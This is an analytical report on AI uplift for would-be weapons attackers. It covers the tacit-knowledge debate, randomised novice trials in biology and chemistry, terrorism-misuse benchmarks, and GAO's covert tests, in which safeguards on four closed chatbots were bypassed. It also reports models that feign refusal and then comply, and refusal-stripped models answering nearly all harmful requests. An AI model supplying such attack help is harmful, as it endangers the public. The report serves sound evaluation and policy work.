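Many specialists explain this history by tacit knowledge. One of them, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that access to technology was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. She is responding to predictions, made since the 1980s, that each new technology would put these weapons within reach of untrained people.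 Her example is the Soviet anthrax programme. The institute that designed the weapon sent full protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce it until the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, bringing the whole effort to five.

If professionals with complete instructions needed that much help, beginners should need more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shares the worry that beginners would miss a model's mistakes, and adds that even correct advice does not give them the skill to carry it out. Secrecy makes this harder because people who are hiding cannot easily consult or learn from others.

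The argument applies best to the weapons it describes. Producing anthrax on an industrial scale involves many stages and many specialists, so it depends on communal knowledge. A small bomb requires much less of that knowledge. Untrained people made bombs throughout the period of the Soviet example, so evidence from state laboratories cannot show that tacit knowledge stops them. Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between, and Danzig's remark about training suggests that the barrier to making them depends heavily on who is trying.

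### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the argument even for biology. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a December 2025 paper for the non-profit research institute RAND, they contend that safety assessments are wrong to rely on tacit knowledge for reassurance. Their first example is the Norwegian far-right extremist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 and then shot people at a youth camp. He had no scientific training, but he carried out complex chemical work using information from the internet.

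Brent and McKelvey draw on this case, and on past efforts to write down how researchers construct viruses, to list "elements of success" in technical projects, such as obtaining materials and performing procedures. They argue that language models can put each element into words. They questioned three models from 2024, one open-weight, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. Nobody carried out the steps, so this part of the paper is evidence about what models can write. Brent and McKelvey's June 2025 preprint adds that existing tests overlook the help models might give to people who are already skilled.

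Part of the disagreement is over how to define *tacit knowledge*. If it means knowledge that nobody can put into words, then anything a model can explain was never tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, describes how the RAND paper breaks the concept into separate capabilities that a model might explain one by one. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers such definitions too narrow because they omit skills that people have without being aware of them. Agreeing on a definition would still leave open the practical question of whether a beginner who is given an explanation can then do the work.

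### What the Norwegian case can support

The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can learn to make a large bomb without a teacher. For explosives, any estimate that sets the chance of success at zero without AI or personal instruction is therefore wrong.

According to the commentary on the RAND paper, he reported that following written instructions was not enough, and that he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. In Kenney's terms, he acquired métis, or practical skill, in the usual way, by practice, and the police did not stop him. The case is therefore evidence that attackers need practice but not an apprenticeship. Experiments with novices have to test whether advice from a model can replace some of that trial and error.

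One success also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. He might have been one of five people who made a serious attempt from written sources in those years, or one of five hundred, and those numbers would imply very different chances for a typical non-expert group. He was also unusually persistent, and most people who become interested in such a project probably have less patience.

The argument is weakest where it moves from his chemistry to virology. Brent and McKelvey assert, as their expert judgement, that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory, but Danzig's comparison of bacteria with chemicals suggests the opposite. The argument doesn't need this step for chemical and explosive attacks, because his case already involved explosives. But he succeeded in 2011 with a search engine, so for those attacks his case is better evidence of how much people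 can do without AI than of danger from AI.

The death tolls of his attacks also fit the pattern in the table. The bomb killed eight people, while the shooting on the same day, which required no chemistry, killed 69.

### Attempts that left no record

The Norwegian attack is well known because it succeeded. If someone downloads a manual, finds it too hard and gives up, there is usually no record of it unless the police happen to search the computer. Gill and colleagues could include only people who had been convicted or had died in an attack, so they left out plots that the security services broke up without a conviction. The Justice Department's 30 bombings came from criminal investigations, which start when a crime has happened or is about to happen.

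The effect can be large. Imagine that 200 people set out to make a weapon from written instructions. Of these, 150 quietly abandon the idea, the police arrest 40, and ten attempt an attack, of which four succeed. A researcher working from court files and news reports would find 50 cases and four successes, a rate of 8%. The true rate is 2%. (The numbers are again invented.)

Arrests create a bias in the other direction, because some of the 40 might have succeeded if left alone. This bias is hard to correct for, since the police may be most likely to catch the least careful plotters, who may also be the least skilled. Unlike arrests, plots that were quietly abandoned don't appear in the record. For weapons that untrained people find difficult, these missing failures are probably the larger problem, and they make written instructions look more effective than they were.

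They would also hide one way a model could make a difference. Suppose that patient, encouraging answers kept more people going, so that 100 gave up instead of 150, and that the rest were arrested or succeeded at the same rates as before. The police would now arrest 80 people, and 20 would attempt an attack. Eight would succeed, twice as many as before, but the researcher would still calculate a success rate of 8%. Only the number of recorded plots would show the change, and that number also depends on police budgets, new laws and the popularity of extremist causes.

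## Experiments with novices

Past attacks cannot show whether people who used written instructions would have succeeded without them. Controlled experiments can answer the same question about models if participants are randomly assigned either to have access to a model or to use only the internet. Random assignment spreads talent, patience and prior knowledge roughly evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in their success rates probably comes from the model. The two rates directly estimate the two probabilities in the uplift formula.

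*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such experiments, lists several ways they can still go wrong. Rewards can greatly affect how well participants do. People in the internet-only group may consult a chatbot at home, which makes the groups more alike and hides some of the uplift. Participants who share equipment may swap tips or spoil each other's work.

How well a harmless task can stand in for the real one depends on the field. In biology, researchers can replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one and keep much of the laboratory technique. Computer crime is even easier to simulate, because volunteers can practise on systems set up for the purpose. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which 157 people did this. Chemistry can be partly simulated, since making a harmless compound requires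 some of the same skills. With explosives, much of the difficulty is in handling something that can kill the person making it, and a harmless substitute removes that difficulty.

No published trial appears to have tested novices on hands-on chemical work as a proxy for making a weapon, and none appears to cover explosives, even in a written exercise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of uplift. Nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the tenth covered several kinds of weapon. Only two trials seem to report a separate result for chemical attacks, and in both of them participants wrote plans but did no practical work.

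### Early exercises

The first exercises had no internet-only group for comparison, so they could not measure how much a model helped. In one 2023 exercise, Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues asked volunteers to use Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The published version mostly refused, but a modified version gave some volunteers most of the information they were looking for.

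According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this early work, researchers at the RAND Corporation then made the missing comparison. They randomly assigned 45 people, in teams, to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly, but there were only 15 teams, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

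OpenAI published a similar study in January 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. (The text of Gupta and colleagues places this study among those without a control group, but their own table correctly records one.)

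### Written plans for chemical attacks

Meta ran one of the two trials with a chemical result before it released Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes teams of two who had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount. One group used the internet, and the other also had Llama 3, connected to web search, programming tools and a library of several hundred scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans and found no significant uplift, either overall or for the chemical scenarios alone.

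This trial is unusually relevant because it involved an open-weight model, a chemical task and some untrained people. However, it is hard to rely on because the model is more than two years old and Meta's account does not give the number of teams, so readers cannot judge how large an effect the trial could have missed.

Gupta and colleagues' trial for Amazon was larger and more recent. Its chemical part had 137 participants, who had all taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in any of these subjects. They planned an attack by a lone person with $7,500. One group used only the internet, one had the model from the start, and one wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

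Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. This rule is strict, since it excludes a real improvement that appears in only one of the two settings. For chemical attacks, no measure showed a material gain. The model did not improve the science in the plans, but revising with its help improved the non-scientific parts, and that gain came close to the threshold.

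The specialists judged that the model taught at the level of an expert in 69% of the chemical cases, but they considered the plans written or revised with it unlikely to succeed. Those with technical expertise gave the plans an average chance of 11% of releasing the chemical as intended, and those with operational expertise gave them 23%.

These ratings are rough. The technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties at 11% too, which implies that they expected nearly every release to harm at least 100 people. But in the database the researchers used for historical comparison, 214 of 387 chemical plots with apparent intent to release an agent led to a release, and only 11 caused 100 or more casualties.

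Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same trial in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They report nearly 800 participants, while Gupta and colleagues count 527 usable entries across all four kinds of weapon. The trial found material uplift for radiological attacks. Because Nova 2.0 Lite is a closed model, Amazon could respond with extra monitoring as well as stronger filters.

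### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of novices doing physical work is in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

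Together, the five tasks used harmless materials to imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

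The main measure, fixed in advance, was success at all three middle tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved this.

The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The most notable difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference by the usual test. This result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the people who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped.

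Participants with models also tended to get further before they stopped. A larger share of them than of the other participants reached each of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, except the last stage of assembling DNA, where the models frequently produced wrong sequences and suggested wrong materials. On average, participants with models completed the cell task about six days sooner. They also sent in their first requests for materials earlier, but their requests were right about as often as those of the others.

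Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, made a similar comparison between two groups of five people. One more person finished in the group with a model than in the group without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small trial.

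### What the low completion rate leaves open

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues planned their experiment on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the three middle tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Hong and colleagues give the forecasts from this companion survey as 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. These forecasts were lower than the planning assumptions but still too high.

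In the event only nine people out of 153 finished. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues later calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect at these low completion rates. If models had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial could therefore have missed an effect that would matter a great deal for policy.

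The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given a rate of 6.6% without models, that interval corresponds to a rate with models of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The data are compatible with models seriously hindering novices, making no difference, or more than doubling their completion rate.

The forecasters expected the completion rate to slightly more than double, which the trial's interval does not exclude. They also expected it to rise by 15 percentage points, which is very hard to reconcile with four completions out of 77. The trial is therefore much better evidence against large absolute gains on this workflow than against large relative ones.

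Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Like the tracked stages, though, it suggests a modest benefit.

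The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. They had expected beginners to find it hard to keep cells alive, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without one. For this task at least, a lack of tacit knowledge hindered novices less than many had assumed, with or without AI.

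### Biology on a computer

A second trial from February 2026 produced a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy each answered many questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet.

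Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold gain, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than its probability. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. The relative gain is large by either measure, but people with models still got most of the problems wrong.

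The average scores, as percentages of the maximum, varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Novices with internet | Novices with models | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5 | 28 | 22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 | 41 | 31 |
| A programming task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 17 | 78 | Not reported |
| Long-Form Virology | 58 | 53 | Not reported |

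Low scores on the first two tests partly reflect strict marking, since participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them may not be entirely fair. For the task in the last row, the researchers gave all participants the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why models made no difference. If they are right, models help with such a task mainly by finding the right source, and a person who already has a good manual would gain less.

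Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they said they were completely certain, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Someone who acted on the answers they were certain of would have been wrong more than half the time.

Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. All the models that Zhang and colleagues name were closed, so this weakens the assumption that closed models withhold much from a person who keeps asking. However, the participants asked test questions, which may look less suspicious than a violent person's requests.

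Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in research by the UK AI Security Institute, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with only the internet. The institute checked the protocols in a laboratory. It also states that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This alone doesn't show how much the model helped, since some of them might have succeeded without it, as many of Hong and colleagues' internet group did with cells. In chemistry, the institute highlights results on how well models answer questions and support laboratory work, but it does not appear to have published a trial of novices.

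### Why the two trials differ

The gap between the February 2026 trials may be smaller than it appears. The laboratory result is imprecise enough to be consistent with a substantial benefit, and the two headline figures measure different things. But completion was so rare in the laboratory, even with models, that statistical noise cannot fully explain the gap.

On a written test, a participant can copy a good answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the work, and several things have to go right in succession. A model that improves each answer may have little effect on the final result if one uncorrected mistake ruins a week's work.

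Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices may have missed such mistakes or not known what to ask next. Much of what participants needed to know was visual, such as what healthy cells look like, which may explain why YouTube was popular. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a photograph.

Tacit knowledge does not fully explain these results. The models seemed to help with keeping cells alive, which depends heavily on practised skill. They failed most clearly at choosing DNA sequences and materials, which people can do on paper. Later models may well make fewer errors of that kind, so this part of the result could soon be out of date. The need for steady hands and a trained eye will probably change more slowly.

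### From volunteers to a violent group

Neither trial studied the non-expert group. The participants in both were more educated than many violent people, and those in the laboratory trial had been taught how to use language models. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no scientific training, assuming they could not act on a model's guidance and would face too many other obstacles. The Norwegian bomber, who had no such training, is a counterexample for explosives.

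Conditions in the laboratory were also easier than those a real group would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, taught safety and allowed unlimited attempts. Participants did not have to hide from neighbours or the police. These advantages should raise success in both groups. Outside the laboratory, the other obstacles would reduce the number of extra successes better advice could produce, as in the worked example.

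A determined person might benefit more from models than the volunteers did, because they could spend far longer on the work and learn to use models better. The volunteers received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study. They had about 156 hours in all, worked at fixed times and were not allowed to study at home. Participants who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed with cells, which is some evidence against a simple effect of practice. But people who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. More time would also help people without models, and a lead of six days might disappear if everyone had a year.

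It is unclear how well results from biology apply to chemistry and explosives. In the laboratory trial, the clearest sign of uplift came on a task that most unaided novices could already do. Too few people completed the harder sequence to reveal an effect. Some bomb-making may be closer to the easier task, since untrained people have done it from written instructions. A model might therefore raise the success rate by more percentage points there than it did in the virus workflow. It might also add very little, because the existing instructions are good enough for people who persist. Only a trial could show which is true, and nobody can safely run one that closely resembles the real task.

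Both trials also compared AI users with people who had the internet but no AI, so they cannot isolate the effect of an open-weight release. Hong and colleagues switched off the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which made the closed models they tested somewhat more like an open-weight model without safeguards. An uplift trial reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* did compare two open models and found no gain, but it covered only biology.

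Open-weight models have probably caught up with the models used in these trials. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on computer-security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag in biology is roughly similar, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of the closed models of mid-2025, though the smaller ones that run on an ordinary computer may not be.

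Trials have trouble keeping up with this pace. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. A METR researcher who helped lead it proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use at each release. If a trial then found a problem, the developer of a closed model could tighten its safeguards. METR notes that this plan fails for releases that cannot be rolled back. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the developer published the weights.

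## Tests of what chatbots tell would-be attackers

Testing a chatbot's answers is much quicker than running a trial with novices, because nobody has to carry out the advice. The tester sends a request like one an attacker might send, and a specialist judges the reply. A small team can compare dozens of models this way and can ask about explosives, which the published trials do not cover.

Tests of what chatbots tell would-be attackers mostly measure compliance, which means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it. A compliant answer may provide no uplift, or added ability to cause harm, because it is wrong or because the user could have found the same information in a minute. Some recent tests are designed to distinguish these cases, with mixed success.

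### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

DW notes that several news organisations had already tried dangerous requests on individual models. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested models more systematically and at its own expense. Its July 2026 press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, gave results for 27 leading models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models were versions modified by third parties.

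The testers listed about 150 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them in this pilot. They collected almost 2,500 responses, or roughly 90 per model, which is three or four per model for each kind of misuse. The averages across all 27 models are therefore much more reliable than the results for a single model on a single kind of misuse. The testers asked all the questions in English, asked no follow-up questions, and did not try again after a refusal.

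The models fully refused 57% of the questions. In another 15% of cases, a model opened with a refusal but then gave the content anyway, so a careless reader could miscount these responses as refusals. Graders judged that around a third of all responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. If none of the full refusals gave uplift, about three-quarters of the other responses did, and the rest answered in some way without adding much.

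The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning improvised chemical weapons. Company policies would suggest the reverse, since they cover chemical weapons and usually leave out conventional bombs. This may be because developers train refusals on the most recognisable requests, and requests about bombs are easy to recognise. The low refusal rate for chemical weapons doesn't show that the answers were any good.

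Models also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and some kinds of planning. If their advice is sound, they might affect a group's chance of staying undetected, although nobody has tested whether they do. The worked example left out this possibility because it assumed that AI changes only a group's information and perhaps its practical skill.

The overall percentages depend on the testers' choices. For identical technical requests, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the user's stated purpose, so a different mix of purposes would have changed the average. A different mix of subjects would also have changed it. The pilot's "around a third" describes this set of questions and is not an estimate of how often real attackers get help.

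The two models modified to remove their trained refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests. High compliance is the intended effect of that modification, but two models are too few for a general estimate. Modification can also make a model perform worse, so these two may have given poorer answers than the original models would have if they had not refused.

Among the other models, Tech Against Terrorism found that openness did not separate the safer ones from the less safe. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. But this kind of ranking reflects both a model's willingness to help and its knowledge, so a model that knows little chemistry can also rank well.

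### The comparison with web searches

The pilot did more than most chatbot tests to address the objection that the information is already online. For a given request, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and compiled what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added. By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Graders considered answers from nine models technically accurate and detailed enough to act on.

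"Beyond publicly available information" is best understood as "beyond what the automated search found", so its significance depends on how good the search was. Language models learn mostly from published text, so they are unlikely to know many secrets. But they can combine facts from scattered sources and fill in steps that each source leaves out, and a short search may miss those sources.

A competent searcher is also the wrong comparison for some non-expert groups. A beginner would find less than the agent did, so the model might add more for that person than the graders recorded. But a beginner would also be less able to use the model's answer, and the pilot cannot show which effect is larger.

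The time limit also means that some of the uplift in the pilot is only saved time. Someone who spends several months on a project can search for far longer than it takes to get an answer from a chatbot, and can look beyond websites. An automated search of written pages would miss the videos that novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found so useful.

### The larger test of October 2026

Three months later the same organisation had tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

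The second condition is very strict, because a single complete answer is enough to fail a model. For example, a hypothetical model that gives such an answer to one in every hundred questions about mass-casualty attacks has a 63% chance of failing a test that includes a hundred of them. The pilot's count of 15 models with at least one answer beyond public information is strict in the same way. There is a good argument for strictness, since one complete answer may be all that an attacker wants. But readers could easily misread the headline "three in five models failed" to mean that models helped in three out of five cases.

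*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that all the modified models failed, so the overall failure rate rises with the number of modified models tested. If 40 of 130 models were modified and 78 failed in total, the overall failure rate would be 60%, but the rate among the other 90 would be 42%. The questions and the pass mark also differed from July's, so the two sets of results do not show whether models became safer or more dangerous in between.

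Comparing a model with its own modified version avoids these problems. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that a small open-weight model from Meta scored 97 before modification and about three afterwards. The test, the questions and most of the model's knowledge stayed the same, so the loss of refusals almost certainly explains the drop. But the score doesn't measure how much of the modified version's output was correct.

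Meta replied that its models go through safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses. Even if both statements are true, the result stands, because an evaluation of the original model does not cover altered versions, and the policies are hard to enforce. The researchers also counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Hugging Face said that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the report's recommendations, which include restrictions on distributing modified models, could undermine open research. The number of repositories is a poor measure of how many people use such models, let alone use them for violence, since many repositories may hold copies of the same few models.

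### The covert tests of closed platforms

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, spent hours testing each of four closed platforms, whereas Tech Against Terrorism asked many models one question at a time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes the tests, which took place in spring 2026. They covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms according to usage statistics.

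GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them only by letter, so readers cannot tell which company's product produced which results. Each of the four platforms produced, in less than 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Safeguards reacted in every test, for instance by refusing, removing text or suspending the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques.

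GAO's results are consistent with the pilot's. Models in the pilot usually refused a single question about explosives, but GAO obtained information about explosives from both platforms it tested on the subject. Both can be true because a refusal rate for single questions doesn't measure what a persistent user would eventually get. GAO tested each platform on only one scenario, so its tests can't show whether the two platforms in the grid scenario would also have helped with a bomb. None of the tests concerned chemical weapons.

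GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and worked with experts to decide which parts it could validate safely. These methods can show that a plan's details are accurate and that its instructions look sound to a specialist, but they are less able to show that an untrained person would follow it successfully. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators may get what they want from a chatbot faster than a non-expert group, and may be better at recognising when they have it.

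GAO made only a loose comparison between the platforms and an ordinary search. It acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says viable plans took hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary does not explain where the longer estimate comes from, and it mentions no group that planned the same attacks with a search engine. The claim that a chatbot saves time is plausible and supported by other studies, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

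Even a large saving in research time might shorten a plot only a little. If a group would need one month for research and five for materials and practice, cutting the research to a day would still leave five months in which the police could notice the plot. For a simpler attack that needs few materials and little practice, research may take up most of the time, and the same saving would matter more.

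Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms. This commitment has some value because the companies can change a closed model after a failure. GAO ran its tests months before it published the report, so some of the weaknesses it describes may already be gone. New weaknesses may have appeared since, and outsiders cannot tell without repeating the tests.

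An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN used accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of ten popular chatbots assisted with planning violent attacks, across more than 700 responses. OpenAI objected to the test. The result is weak evidence about uplift because it doesn't show whether the chatbots added anything to a web search. It is still relevant to child protection, since a chatbot should not help a 13-year-old plan an attack in any case.

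### From compliance to uplift

A chatbot's answer increases a would-be attacker's chance of success only if it is correct, the attacker can use it, and it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them. Tests of chatbots provide some evidence about whether answers are correct, but almost none about the other two conditions.

Accuracy is hard to judge from text alone. A specialist can spot familiar errors, but instructions can also fail because of a detail that looks right on paper. In biology, researchers can check for this by trying a protocol with harmless materials, as the UK AI Security Institute did. A nonprofit that tests answers about bombs or chemical weapons has no similar check. Its graders have to rely on what they know, and a fluent, well-organised answer may look more reliable than it is.

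Differences in accuracy can also reverse a ranking based on refusals. For example, a small modified model might answer 90% of harmful requests but get only 10% of its answers right, while a much more capable closed model answers 20% and gets 70% right. Out of 100 harmful requests, the first would give nine correct answers and the second 14, yet the second would look far safer in a table of refusal rates. Tech Against Terrorism similarly argues that a refusal rate is not a safety rating and that the severity of the help matters more than how often a model refuses.

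The organisation calls its pilot "a deliberately conservative floor" because the testers asked single questions in one language and covered a small part of their list. That is a reasonable description of how often chatbots comply, since people who ask again or ask differently will get more answers than people who stop at the first refusal. But the pilot's results are not necessarily a floor for how much chatbots help attackers, because some of the answers that graders counted as useful may contain errors, and some would be of no use to a beginner who lacks materials or skill.

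Test results also depend on who writes the questions. Terrorism specialists know what an attacker would need to find out and can ask about it precisely. Hong and colleagues suspected that some of their novices did not know what to ask next. A real non-expert group might therefore ask vaguer questions and get vaguer answers, though it could refine its questions during a conversation.

The benchmark's developers reply that looking for one decisive answer is a mistake, because small pieces of help add up over a long conversation in which a model corrects misunderstandings, eases doubts and makes the user feel that someone takes the project seriously. But a test made of single questions cannot measure an effect that builds over weeks, and a grader cannot tell from an answer whether it would have encouraged anyone.

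Among published studies, Gupta and colleagues' trial comes closest to connecting expert ratings of a model's answers with the quality of novices' plans. In its chemical part, specialists rated the model's teaching highly, but the model did not materially improve the plans. Even the answers that graders find most alarming may therefore do little to improve a novice's plan.

### Why failures of closed models count both ways

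GAO tested no open-weight models, but its results support both sides of the debate about them. They show that violent people can get dangerous help from AI products that anyone can use. However, a person who can get that help from a closed chatbot gains less by downloading an open-weight model.

The invented numbers from the worked example show how strong this effect can be. There, an open-weight model raised the figure for information to 0.9 and the overall chance of success to 2.7%. What the model adds depends on how much closed chatbots hold back:

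| What closed chatbots withhold | Information | Chance of success without the open-weight model | Added by the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything useful | 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| Some of it | 0.8 | 2.4% | 0.3 points |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 2.7% | 0 points |

In the bottom row, AI as a whole has raised the chance of success as far as it can by supplying information, and publishing the weights makes no difference. The GAO tests suggest that the situation in spring 2026 was fairly close to this, at least for persistent users. The tests may be evidence of how dangerous AI has become, but they also weaken the case against open weights.

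The table assumes that people are equally likely to stay undetected with either kind of model. But GAO's requests set off safeguards every time, and a company that suspends an account has a record of what happened. Running a modified model privately leaves no such record. If monitoring cut the chance of staying undetected from 0.5 to 0.4, as in the earlier example, closed chatbots that withheld nothing would give attackers a 2.2% chance of success, and the open-weight model would still add about half a percentage point.

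GAO's staff also had to put in more effort to work around repeated obstacles, while the modified models in the pilot answered nearly everything at the first request. Some people would give up on a closed chatbot after a refusal or a suspended account. Others may find setting up their own model harder than continuing to try a familiar app.

The balance can also change after an open-weight model is published. If the four companies keep their promise and their safeguards improve, closed chatbots move up the table, and the contribution of open-weight models already in circulation grows from nothing towards 1.2 points. Better safeguards on closed models therefore protect the public only to the extent that violent people do not switch to open ones. The October research found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, but such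 research would have most trouble detecting private use.

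## Safety tests of open-weight models

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months on general tests of ability. Whether that delay protects anyone depends on what a non-expert group wants to know. If older models can already explain the simpler kinds of chemical and explosive attack, the delay gives little protection against them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

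Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability, and counted the days since that closed model became available. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

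These figures depend on the date they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so open models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

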